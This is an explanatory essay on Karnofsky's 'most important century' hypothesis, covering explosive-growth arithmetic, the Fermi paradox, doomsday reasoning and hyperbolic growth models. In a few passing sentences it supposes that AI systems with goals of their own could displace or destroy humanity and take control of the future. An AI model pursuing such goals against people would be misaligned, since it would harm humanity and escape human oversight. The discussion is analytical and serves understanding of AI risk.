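# The argument that AI makes the twenty-first century the most important in history

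## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

The most important century hypothesis is the claim that the twenty-first century could matter more for humanity than any other, chiefly because of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that people may build AI this century that can do the work of scientists and engineers. Such AI could speed up invention and economic growth so much that changes one might have expected to take many thousands of years happen within decades or less. The resulting civilization could last for billions of years and spread across the galaxy, and its character could depend on how this transition goes.

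Holden Karnofsky made the case in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He published an outline, *"Most important century" series*, on 30 June, developed it in eleven posts, and added a summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, on 24 September.

Karnofsky wrote the posts partly out of frustration. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a belief, but the reasons for it were scattered across conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs. Its staff had started to write these reasons down in long technical reports that a sceptic could criticise, but the reports were dense and nobody had connected them. He wanted the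 posts to connect them for lay readers, particularly people who want to improve the world and had not considered that this century might be the most important. He also said he hoped for criticism that might change his mind.

In his EA Forum outline of *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky (2021) called it "very unclear" whether the transition would be good or bad. The technology he has in mind could end disease and poverty, or it could give a few rulers absolute power over everyone else.

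Karnofsky came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out bed nets against malaria. Some effective altruists go on to longtermism, which *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) describes as a particular concern that the long-run future goes well. The usual reason for this concern is that if civilization survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now. Longtermism explains why Karnofsky cares so much about billions of years, but his factual claims don't depend on it. A reader who cares only about people alive today would still want to know whether he is right about the next few decades.

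### Growth rates and the kind of AI at issue

A growth rate is the percentage by which an economy's yearly output rises, adjusted for inflation. Because growth compounds, doubling times give a better feel for it. An economy that grows at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2% a year, about the pace of the richest countries, it doubles in 35 years. Gross world product, the value of the world's yearly output, has lately grown faster than 2% a year because poorer countries have been catching up. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman put it at $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000.

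Explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months and grows as much in a decade as it would in 130 years at 2%. At 100%, it doubles every year. In *What is Economic Growth?*, a Cold Takes explainer for readers new to economics, Karnofsky suggests picturing a world that changes as much each year as ours does every few decades.

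The series uses two terms for the AI that might cause this. Transformative AI is the broader one. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete tests. For example, AI would probably qualify if it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of human labour. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later used the term for AI that drives growth in gross world product to about 20–30% a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

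PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is a narrower term. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky uses it for AI that can do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. This could be one system or many specialised ones that together do that work. He coined the term partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that could run a research programme but could not comfort a friend would be enough for his thesis.

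### The premises

Spread over eleven posts, the argument can be hard to see whole. It comes down to six premises.

1. A civilization that began on Earth could eventually spread through the galaxy.
2. Present growth is abnormal. A few percent a year has lasted for only about two centuries, and it cannot last for another ten thousand years.
3. AI that automates research could make growth explosive, because more AI would produce more ideas, and more ideas would produce more AI.
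4. The civilization that results could be stable for a very long time, with its values or rulers fixed in place.
5. AI of this kind will probably arrive this century.
6. People alive now can affect how the transition goes.

The argument depends least on the observation that present growth is abnormal, which is included to make dramatic change easier to believe. Karnofsky concedes in *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the posts on Cold Takes, that his conclusions would still look about right without a long history of acceleration, though somewhat weaker. The case for explosive growth depends more on economic models of what happens when machines can do research. The prospect of settling the galaxy determines how much is at stake. It also makes dramatic change easier to believe, since anyone who expects it to happen eventually already believes that we live very near the start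 of something enormous.

Karnofsky calls stability one of the less developed parts of the series, and thinks most of the spirit of the hypothesis would survive without it. That seems right for part of what he claims. If humans hand over control of events to some other kind of mind, the handover is momentous for humans whether or not the new order lasts. But the claim about billions of years depends on stability, because a civilization that keeps remaking itself would soon undo whatever its founders chose.

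The argument needs all three of the remaining premises, which concern research, timing and influence. If automated research gives only a modest boost, or arrives in 2300, this century is no longer special. (AI could conceivably displace humans slowly, with no growth explosion, but Karnofsky offers speed as the reason a distant future might suddenly be close.) Influence matters because he means more by "important" than "eventful". He writes on the summary page, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, that the people living now would have the chance to affect huge numbers of people to come. He is also least sure about this premise. He writes that many of the things one might do could make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. So he closes with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action.

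### Two meanings of "most important" and a probability

Karnofsky attaches two different claims to his title, and readers who run them together will misjudge how much he is asserting.

The more modest claim is that this century could be the most important one for humans. Civilization could end, or could change so much that humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events. Digital people (minds that run as software) or AI systems with goals of their own might take over that role. Either way, this would be the best opportunity humans ever get to shape what comes after them. Earlier generations also affected the outcome, but Karnofsky thinks their effects were too chaotic for anyone to have steered it deliberately. Other centuries could still matter more to other beings. He suggests that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been the one in which humans began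 to emerge.

The bolder claim is that this century is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. On this view, whatever becomes the new main force in the world builds highly stable civilizations with fixed values, and these fill the galaxy for billions of years. If enough of those values become fixed before 2100, no other century could be as important.

On Cold Takes he gives rough odds for each, on the condition that something like PASTA arrives this century: at least 50% for the claim about humans and at least 25% for the claim about the galaxy. To remove the condition one has to multiply by the chance that such AI arrives, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, put at about two in three by 2100. The sums are short:

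- humans no longer the main force: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- a stable, galaxy-wide civilization as well: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

Karnofsky's headline figure of 15–30% for his hypothesis comes from these sums. The 30% is for the claim about humans and the 15% is for the claim about the galaxy, both rounded down a little, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate.

The two-in-three estimate has a good deal of analysis behind it. The two estimates of one-half matter just as much to the product, but they are closer to bare judgement, and Karnofsky says he does not mean them precisely. He also says he could sympathise with someone who gave transformative AI only a one-in-three chance by 2100, which would lower the results to 1/6 and 1/12. I would read his overall figure as "quite possible, less likely than not". That is still a very large probability for a claim of this kind, and philosophers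 dispute whether any evidence could support it. It also means that he is not asking anyone to act on a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff. In the interview he raised the idea that a 0.1% chance might justify much of the same work, but said he was not really sure that it would.

He is not strongly committed to the title's literal claim. He chose "most important century" largely as a wake-up call, and he would consider the series right about what matters if its broad picture turned out to be correct, even if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

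### Where the ideas came from

Karnofsky says that he has "few-to-no claims to originality", and the main ideas are older. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". By 2015 he was suggesting that this might be the critical period in the history of the universe, if no other intelligent beings exist to found a galaxy-wide civilization. As MacAskill points out, Parfit mostly asserted this while discussing other things. Parfit also spoke of centuries in the plural and gave AI no special role, whereas Karnofsky's series names AI as the mechanism and the twenty-first century as the date.

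In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed this idea further, arguing that an AI that improves itself might far surpass humans within days or weeks, and that its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within its reach. Karnofsky also concludes that the arrival of advanced AI could settle the long-run future, but he makes weaker assumptions. His argument requires AI that is easy to copy and about as good as people at research, including research into making more AI. It doesn't require AI that is cleverer than people or able to rewrite its own mind.

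He takes much of the economics from the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2000 paper, Hanson argued that history looks like a series of growth modes, each far faster than the one before, and that the next could double the economy about every two weeks. Hanson also wrote an early version of the argument that present growth must run into physical limits, and a book about an economy of copied human minds.

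Much of the rest comes from Open Philanthropy's own staff, who wrote about a third of the works on the series' reading list, Cold Takes' *Key sources for the "most important century" series*. Roodman extrapolated the long-run growth of the world economy. Tom Davidson asked whether AI could make growth explosive, and separately how likely advanced AI would look to someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build it. Cotra estimated when enough computing power would be affordable, drawing on Joe Carlsmith's study of how much computation a human brain performs. Outside experts reviewed most of the key reports. Even so, the reports should not be treated as independent evidence, because their authors were colleagues working for the same funder, on questions it had chosen because it already took the hypothesis seriously.

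### Karnofsky's interests

Karnofsky has close ties to the industry he writes about. He sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, president of the rival AI company Anthropic, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). There he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

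In the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, Karnofsky credits a huge amount of his thinking to Dario Amodei and the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, and thanks Daniela Amodei for reading the earliest drafts. The Amodeis had already co-founded Anthropic by then, and an AI company gains if people believe that AI is the most consequential technology in history.

Karnofsky was already arguing in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, well before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020. This is only a partial defence, because the same essay lists Dario Amodei among the close friends who served as his technical advisers. Readers can check the growth arithmetic and the published models for themselves. But the bare judgements, above all the two halves in the 15–30% figure, are best taken as the view of a well-informed insider with a stake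 in the answer.

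## The claim that every view of humanity's long-term future is wild

Most people who hear that they may be living in the most important century suspect a mistake. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, the first post of the series, Karnofsky says this suspicion was probably the biggest reason he doubted the argument for years. He responds by arguing that the alternatives are strange too, not that his own view is less strange than it looks.

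Karnofsky argues that humans, or machines descended from them, have a decent chance of eventually spreading through the galaxy, and that nobody else appears to have done so. People alive today may therefore live in the short interval between a nearly lifeless galaxy and a populated one, on the planet that the settlers will come from. He calls a view "wild" if it puts us in a time so special that we should do a double take. He thinks expansion might be bad, especially if it kept other life from ever emerging, and he does not recommend it.

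### The galaxy's timeline

Karnofsky plots the history of the galaxy on a single linear timeline. It begins with the universe about 13.77 billion years ago, and the milestones between intelligent life and space travel fall close together just before the present. Expansion through the galaxy then takes about 1.4 billion years, and tens of billions more years follow.

He got the figure of 1.4 billion years by dividing the distance to the outer edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast spacecraft already built, and he expects the real figure to be much lower. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most published estimates are around ten million years. At that pace, filling the galaxy would take less than a thousandth of the time since the Big Bang.

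The claim that we live in a strange time depends on a future that hasn't happened yet. In a comment on the EA Forum edition of *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), one reader estimated that people alive today account for about 15% of all human experience so far, so living now is not remarkable by the standards of the past. Karnofsky replied that what he finds wild is how early we are compared with everyone who would live in a settled galaxy. Nobody has observed that we are early in this sense, since it is true only if that huge future arrives.

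### Three positions

Karnofsky thinks expansion into space could start this century. Spacecraft would mine materials, make robots and computers, and build settlements that run on starlight. This would be a strange coincidence, because out of hundreds of billions of stars, ours would produce the beings that fill the galaxy, and we would be among the first of an enormous number of people.

Karnofsky describes a "conservative" who accepts all this but expects it to take much longer. Perhaps AI is harder to develop than it looks and expansion is 500 years away. He then extends the delay to 100,000 years, ten times the span since civilization began in the Levant, with economies stagnating and civilizations rising and falling before the first settlers leave. Even then, we would be living near the start of the expansion. The past and the expansion together take up about 15 billion years, so on a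 chart 1,500 pixels wide, the delay would move the launch by a hundredth of a pixel.

Assuming such a delay is a stronger claim than it sounds, though, because people have to survive it. In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) takes 15% as a plausible chance of existential catastrophe this century and calculates what would happen if the risk stayed at that level every century. Extinction would be more likely than not within 450 years, and more than 99% likely within 3,000. For an even chance of lasting 100,000 years, the average risk would have to be below about 0.07% a century. So a conservative who thinks today's risk is close to 15% must expect it to drop about two-hundredfold, and fairly soon, which would make the present an unusual time.

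The sceptic thinks nobody from Earth will ever fill the galaxy. Interstellar settlement may be impossible, nobody may want it enough, or humanity may destroy itself first. If AI systems with goals of their own destroyed humanity, however, they could expand instead. Aliens might already be here in hiding, though they would then be leaving a vast amount of starlight unused. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests more generally that perhaps no intelligent civilization can keep up exponential growth. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) searches for unexciting explanations, on the principle that humanity holds no special place in the universe.

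Karnofsky gives the sceptic's possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But he calls it wild to be nearly certain that one of them is true, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology, what people will choose over thousands of years, or aliens.

Karnofsky's title claims too much. He calls expansion wild because it would put us at an extraordinary moment, but he calls scepticism wild because he thinks the sceptic is overconfident. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that we die out on Earth is not overconfident, and the future they mostly expect is quite ordinary, since species go extinct all the time. Karnofsky agreed in the EA Forum comments that simple extinction before any real expansion would not be particularly wild. His argument still supports the more modest claim that it's hard to rule the wild futures out.

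### What an empty galaxy shows

The apparent absence of alien civilizations is the subject of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, separate two puzzles that people often confuse. The first is that astronomers have detected no signals. The second is that no aliens have settled the Earth, although even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of the galaxy's age.

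The lack of detected alien signals proves little. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled planets on which life arises, advances and dies back at random, and estimated the probability that a signal would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that humans have been able to detect one. The median probability was under 0.42 across a wide range of assumptions, and under 0.06 if planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to reach the signalling stage, as Earth did. Karnofsky's argument depends on the absence of alien settlers, which is stronger evidence.

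He relies on Sandberg and colleagues to interpret the absence of visible alien civilizations. They attribute the Fermi paradox to how people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long such a civilization lasts. People usually put in one best guess for each factor. A toy example shows why this misleads. Suppose the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because a few low factors can make the product tiny.

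Based on its own estimates of the uncertainties, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no other civilizations. Accounting for this raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure comes from hearing no signals from nearby stars, and the high one from the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy. But the lack of settlers is informative only if civilizations can settle galaxies, so it gives a sceptic who thinks interstellar settlement is impossible no reason to think we are alone.

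It also matters which step is the improbable one. We should worry if civilizations usually collapse before they spread, as *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) suggests they may, but not if the improbable step is the beginning of life, which we have already passed. Sandberg and colleagues think it probably is the beginning of life. They estimate that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans about 200 orders of magnitude, compared with roughly eight for how long civilizations last, and the evidence mostly changes our estimate of the factor we know least about. Collapse would also have to be nearly universal to explain why we see no other civilizations, since many could remain even if 99% destroyed themselves. Karnofsky agrees, but says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would count heavily against his view,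 because whatever had stopped those beings from expanding would probably stop us.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that humanity is early, which is a separate claim from its being alone. The paper assumes that evolution had to pass through *n* "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* then grows as *tⁿ*. If *n* is 6, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilization. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some of them lasting two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should appear long after ours.

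Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that "grabby" civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light and leave no room for newcomers, so a new civilization can arise only in a region they haven't yet reached. In their model, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. This is compatible with Karnofsky's timeline. With about one such civilization per million galaxies, our descendants would probably still have the Milky Way to themselves, though not the whole universe.

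The hard steps are open to doubt. Mills and colleagues propose that complex life had to wait until the Earth's surface could support it and was not especially improbable after that, although they don't claim to have falsified the older model. If they are right, we may not be unusually early, but the empty galaxy becomes harder to explain. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) doesn't rely on hard steps and calculates how little expansion it would take to fill the universe. If self-spreading probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half of it by now. Kipping also warns that our existence in an unfilled region may tell us little about how full the rest is, because people like us would arise only in the gaps even if 99.9% of the universe were full.

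Karnofsky doubts that such selection effects make our position any less wild. They may explain why a young civilization sees empty space, but he pointed out in the comments that a person would still expect to live in a later, more populous civilization.

### Strangeness as a warning sign

That thought is close to the doomsday argument, which treats our being early in human history as evidence against a vast future. In Mogensen's example, you are the 60-billionth human, the total number who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and you start out 95% confident in the larger number. If you reason as though you were randomly chosen from all humans who will ever live, you were a thousand times more likely to be the 60-billionth if the total is 100 billion. Your odds of 19 to 1 for the larger total therefore fall to 0.019 to 1, leaving you about 98% confident that humanity will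 die out fairly soon.

Few people are persuaded by this, and Mogensen thinks the argument fails. A common reply is that we should start by giving more weight to hypotheses on which more people exist. Here that favours the larger total by a thousand to one, which exactly cancels the shift. However, he thinks a version about importance survives. If people in this dangerous period can affect whether trillions of others ever live, they are among the most important people who will ever exist, and by the same arithmetic, a randomly chosen person is far less likely to be one of them if the future is long. He argues that the common reply doesn't work against this version because we have already used the extra weight to cancel the evidence from our position in space and time, and can't use it again.

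He leans towards the conclusion that we have much less influence over the long-run future than we think. This does not affect Karnofsky's timeline, but it weakens his case for the importance of people alive now, because expansion might begin soon even if we have little influence over it.

The simulation argument, associated with Nick Bostrom, casts doubt on the timeline. A galaxy-wide civilization could run huge numbers of simulated histories, including ones set at its own beginning. Most minds that seem to live just before the expansion would then be inside simulations and wrong about their prospects. In the EA Forum comments, a reader called ofer replied with the analogy of a newly elected president who reflects that people who wrongly believe they are president outnumber real presidents. She should govern anyway, because the country needs its real president to do the job and the others'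 mistake does little harm. That seems right about how to act, but it isn't evidence that humanity can expand across the galaxy.

In the same discussion, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, worried that people make mistakes about their place in history and may be biased towards finding it important. Anyone who concludes that he lives at the hinge of history therefore has a sizeable chance of being wrong, and Garfinkel didn't see how the strangeness of other futures changed this. Paul Christiano answered that living anywhere near the start of galactic expansion is almost as improbable as living at the hinge, so someone who accepts the first has already accepted most of the improbability. To avoid it, a doubter would have to deny that the stars are real or that people could spread to them, and doubts about when AI will arrive wouldn't help much.

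### From a special era to a special century

Christiano's reply has merit, but "almost as improbable" leaves out a large step. Karnofsky writes that his view and the conservative one are the same "in the scheme of things". But 100,000 years is a thousand centuries, and his thesis singles out one of them. The two views are the same only if it doesn't matter in which of those centuries the expansion begins, and in that case the argument is no evidence for the claim in the series' title that this century is the most important.

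The remark reflects Karnofsky's habit, explained in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, of trying to see history as a billions-of-years-old observer would. He does this partly out of longtermism and partly because it makes him more open to strange possibilities. These are reasons to care about the long run, but they don't help establish when anything will happen. In the comments, he conceded that the conservative view is in one sense significantly less wild than his own, and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He maintained only that moving from that view to his shouldn't require an inordinate burden of proof.

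Garfinkel quantified this step, in reasoning that Karnofsky said sounded right to him. If robust, familiar evidence justifies at least a 20% credence that the most consequential century in history falls within the next 10,000 years, dividing that equally among the hundred centuries gives ours 0.2%. That is much higher than the starting point some philosophers use, but about a hundred times lower than Karnofsky's 15–30%. If the 20% were spread over 100,000 years instead, our century would get only 0.02%.

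Other considerations narrow the era. Present growth, for example, cannot continue for another ten thousand years. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought we had entered a "time of perils", in which a species on Earth can for the first time either destroy itself or secure its future by spreading to other planets. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Mogensen quotes, expected the grave danger to last about a century and a half. If they are right, the decisive era may be only a few centuries long. But the galaxy would look just as empty if AI that can automate research were 500 years away, so the case for this century in particular has to come from evidence about AI.

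## Accelerating growth in history and the limit on future growth

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky next supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, a little slower than it grows now. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰ times its present size, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. He estimates that the Milky Way has at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, using a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Even with that many atoms, each one would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

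People have been farming for more than 8,200 years, so that is not a long time by the standards of human history. People also couldn't bring in more atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, because even light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way.

Because growth compounds, the exact assumptions make little difference to when growth hits its limit. If settlers could use only a hundredth of the galaxy's atoms, the economy would reach the limit about 230 years sooner. If each atom could support a trillion times more output than Karnofsky supposes, the economy would reach it about 1,400 years later.

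The argument is adapted from Robin Hanson's *Limits To Growth* (2009). Hanson assumed that the economy would keep doubling every fifteen years, and found that it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Every atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people living as we do.

Growth in energy use would reach a limit sooner. The physicist Thomas Murphy assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate people would need the entire output of the Sun within 1,400 years, and that of all the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars within 2,500. If all that energy were used on Earth, Murphy calculated in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, waste heat would make the planet's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy's source. He expects growth in energy use to end within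 a century or two, and in 2022 he made the case to other physicists in a *Nature Physics* paper, *Limits to economic growth*.

### Whether value needs matter

Limits on atoms and energy may not limit economic output, which measures what people will pay for. A better song, for example, needs no more atoms than a worse one. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to Hanson in a post on Econlib (2009). He asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever inside simulations once virtual reality works well, with each of us presiding over a private utopia.

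Hanson replied that people can't value anything that much. If growth goes into better lives rather than more lives, somebody must eventually enjoy a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. Suppose the benefit people get from income rises with its square root, which is one way to represent caution about risk. Today's average income, about twenty times subsistence, is then worth about 4.5 units to someone living at subsistence. An income 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence is worth 10⁷⁰ units, so even one chance in 10⁶⁹ of getting it is worth 10. This person should therefore turn down a guaranteed twentyfold rise for the chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and get a 1 on every one. Hanson thinks no experience could be enjoyable enough for a human being to take that bet. Caplan answered that a person who was a god in his own virtual world would be infinitely better off than we are. Hanson asked whether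 anyone would really give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of such a life.

Murphy answers that if the economy kept growing on a fixed supply of energy, energy's share of total spending would shrink towards nothing, until one person could cheaply buy the whole supply. He considers this absurd, because everybody needs energy to eat. He therefore expects energy's share to settle at some minimum, perhaps 5%, after which the other 95% of the economy can't grow either.

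In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky makes assumptions as favorable to the objection as he can. He supposes, implausibly, that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is that good, and as many people having such a year as there are atoms in the galaxy. The total value would be about 3 × 10⁷⁸ times that of today's economy, and 2% growth would reach it in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 115 years earlier.) For 2% growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

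He doesn't offer this as a proof. Growth of 2% a year for ten thousand years is possible in theory, since nobody knows how much value a given amount of matter can hold. But he questions why anyone would expect it when the trend is only a couple of hundred years old. He also suspects that a civilization capable of such experiences would have worked out the best ways to arrange matter, and so would approach the limit quickly rather than grow at 2% a year for millennia.

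Karnofsky points out that the reply assumes growth means growth in what people really value. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing each year with a recent one at the prices of the time, and a long chain of such comparisons could in principle keep rising while lives hardly improved. Measured growth might therefore continue past the limit set by the number of atoms, without life getting 2% better every year.

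### What the limit implies about this century

Even if the limit is real, it doesn't follow that anything unusual will happen before 2100. Growth could continue at 2% for 3,000 years and then stop. It could also fade so slowly that nobody noticed. If the growth rate started at 2% and halved every 500 years, it would fall to about 1.7% over the next century. The economy would eventually level off at about 1.6 million times its present size, far below the limits that Hanson and Karnofsky describe.

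Karnofsky draws a more modest conclusion. The twentieth and twenty-first centuries are the fastest-growing so far, and he thinks this one will probably be among the eighty or so fastest ever. The economy can grow at today's rate in at most about 82 more centuries, unless it shrinks in others. This makes our century unusual, and he later uses the figure in arguing about how improbable his thesis is. But ranking among the eighty fastest-growing centuries falls far short of showing that ours is the most important.

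The arithmetic is a better argument against treating steady growth as the safe assumption and everything else as speculation. Steady growth has to end, and Karnofsky describes three ways it might.

Under stagnation, growth slows and then stops, and politics becomes about dividing a fixed economic output. Murphy expects this and wants people to prepare for it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* also argues for near-zero growth in the long run, citing Hanson's calculation and limits on energy and computation.

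Under explosion, growth accelerates until it reaches the limits. An economy that doubled every year would use up the galaxy's atoms, in the sense above, within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20. Explosion therefore also ends in stagnation, but much sooner and at a vastly higher level.

Under collapse, a catastrophe ends civilization or sets it back so far that it never again grows as it does today. Karnofsky lists climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as serious dangers, following the philosopher Toby Ord. Some economists think ordinary growth could itself cause collapse. Naudé (2023) argues in *Melancholy Hues* that societal collapse is inevitable because the economy is overshooting what the planet can support, though he thinks a well-managed collapse could prepare the way for a new kind of growth.

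Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of the three, because growth has sped up over thousands of years. He sees a similar pattern in science and technology. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which begins in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He admits that such books may favour the recent past, and a count of discoveries also rises because more people are alive to make them. The argument therefore has to depend mainly on the economic record.

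### How growth can reach infinity

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. The usual equation is

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

where Y is output, t is time in years, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aYᵇ. If b is zero, g never changes and growth is exponential. If b is greater than zero, each 1% added to output raises the growth rate by about b%, so that dg/dt = bg². This means that 1/g falls by exactly b every year. It reaches zero, which is to say that growth becomes infinitely fast, after 1/(b × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start.

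For example, suppose growth starts at 2% a year and b is 0.5. Then 1/g starts at 50, falls by 0.5 each year and reaches zero after 100 years. The growth rate is 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75, 20% after 90 and 40% after 95. The first doubling of output takes 29 years, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. Someone living through the first 50 years would see very little unusual.

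Economists have a reason to expect b to be positive, because people can share ideas without using them up. Any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing, whereas one farmer's use of a field keeps others off it. In an example from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation, taking each from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

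For most of history, people were part of a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output.

No actual economy can reach infinite output. Roodman notes that the time new ideas take to spread is enough by itself to prevent it. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a predicted infinity as a sign that the system is about to change its behaviour. Running out of natural resources could cause such a change. When Roodman gave his simulated economy a stock of resources that production uses up, output grew explosively until the stock ran out, then crashed.

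### Fitting the curve to history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. It began to fail decades earlier, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. But it described the past quite well. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette found that population grew faster than exponentially from the year 0 until about 1970, and that world output did so until 2000. Output grew roughly with the square of population between 1 CE and 1973, according to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012).

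The economist Michael Kremer strengthened the case for this idea in 1993. He assumed that for most of history extra output went into feeding more people at about the same standard of living, which let him use population as a proxy for output. He estimated how the growth rate changed with population over a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports Kremer's estimate of b as 1.22 for data up to 1960.

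Roodman preferred to model output directly. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He used standard estimates of past population and the economic historian Angus Maddison's reconstructions of past incomes.

He also added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation to account for events such as plagues, wars and inventions, which push an economy off its path. Because growth in the model speeds up further growth, an early shock can have enormous effects later. The mathematics for the shocks came from finance, where analysts use it to model share prices. He then ran the fitted model many times from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty runs the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. Actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles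 of the simulated histories.

Roodman's estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the 2019 economy, economic output in the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. These figures are valid only if history follows the kind of curve the equation describes. The range accounts only for random shocks and errors in fitting that curve.

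World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate and Roodman's b into the simple formula gives a rough date for infinite output near 2069, rather than 2047, because the world was already growing more slowly than his curve implied. His best-fit line also has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would take about 11% growth a year for eighteen years. Karnofsky notes that world growth has generally stayed below about 7% even in good years. Roodman reposted the technical paper in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019, so the 2047 date doesn't reflect growth since then.

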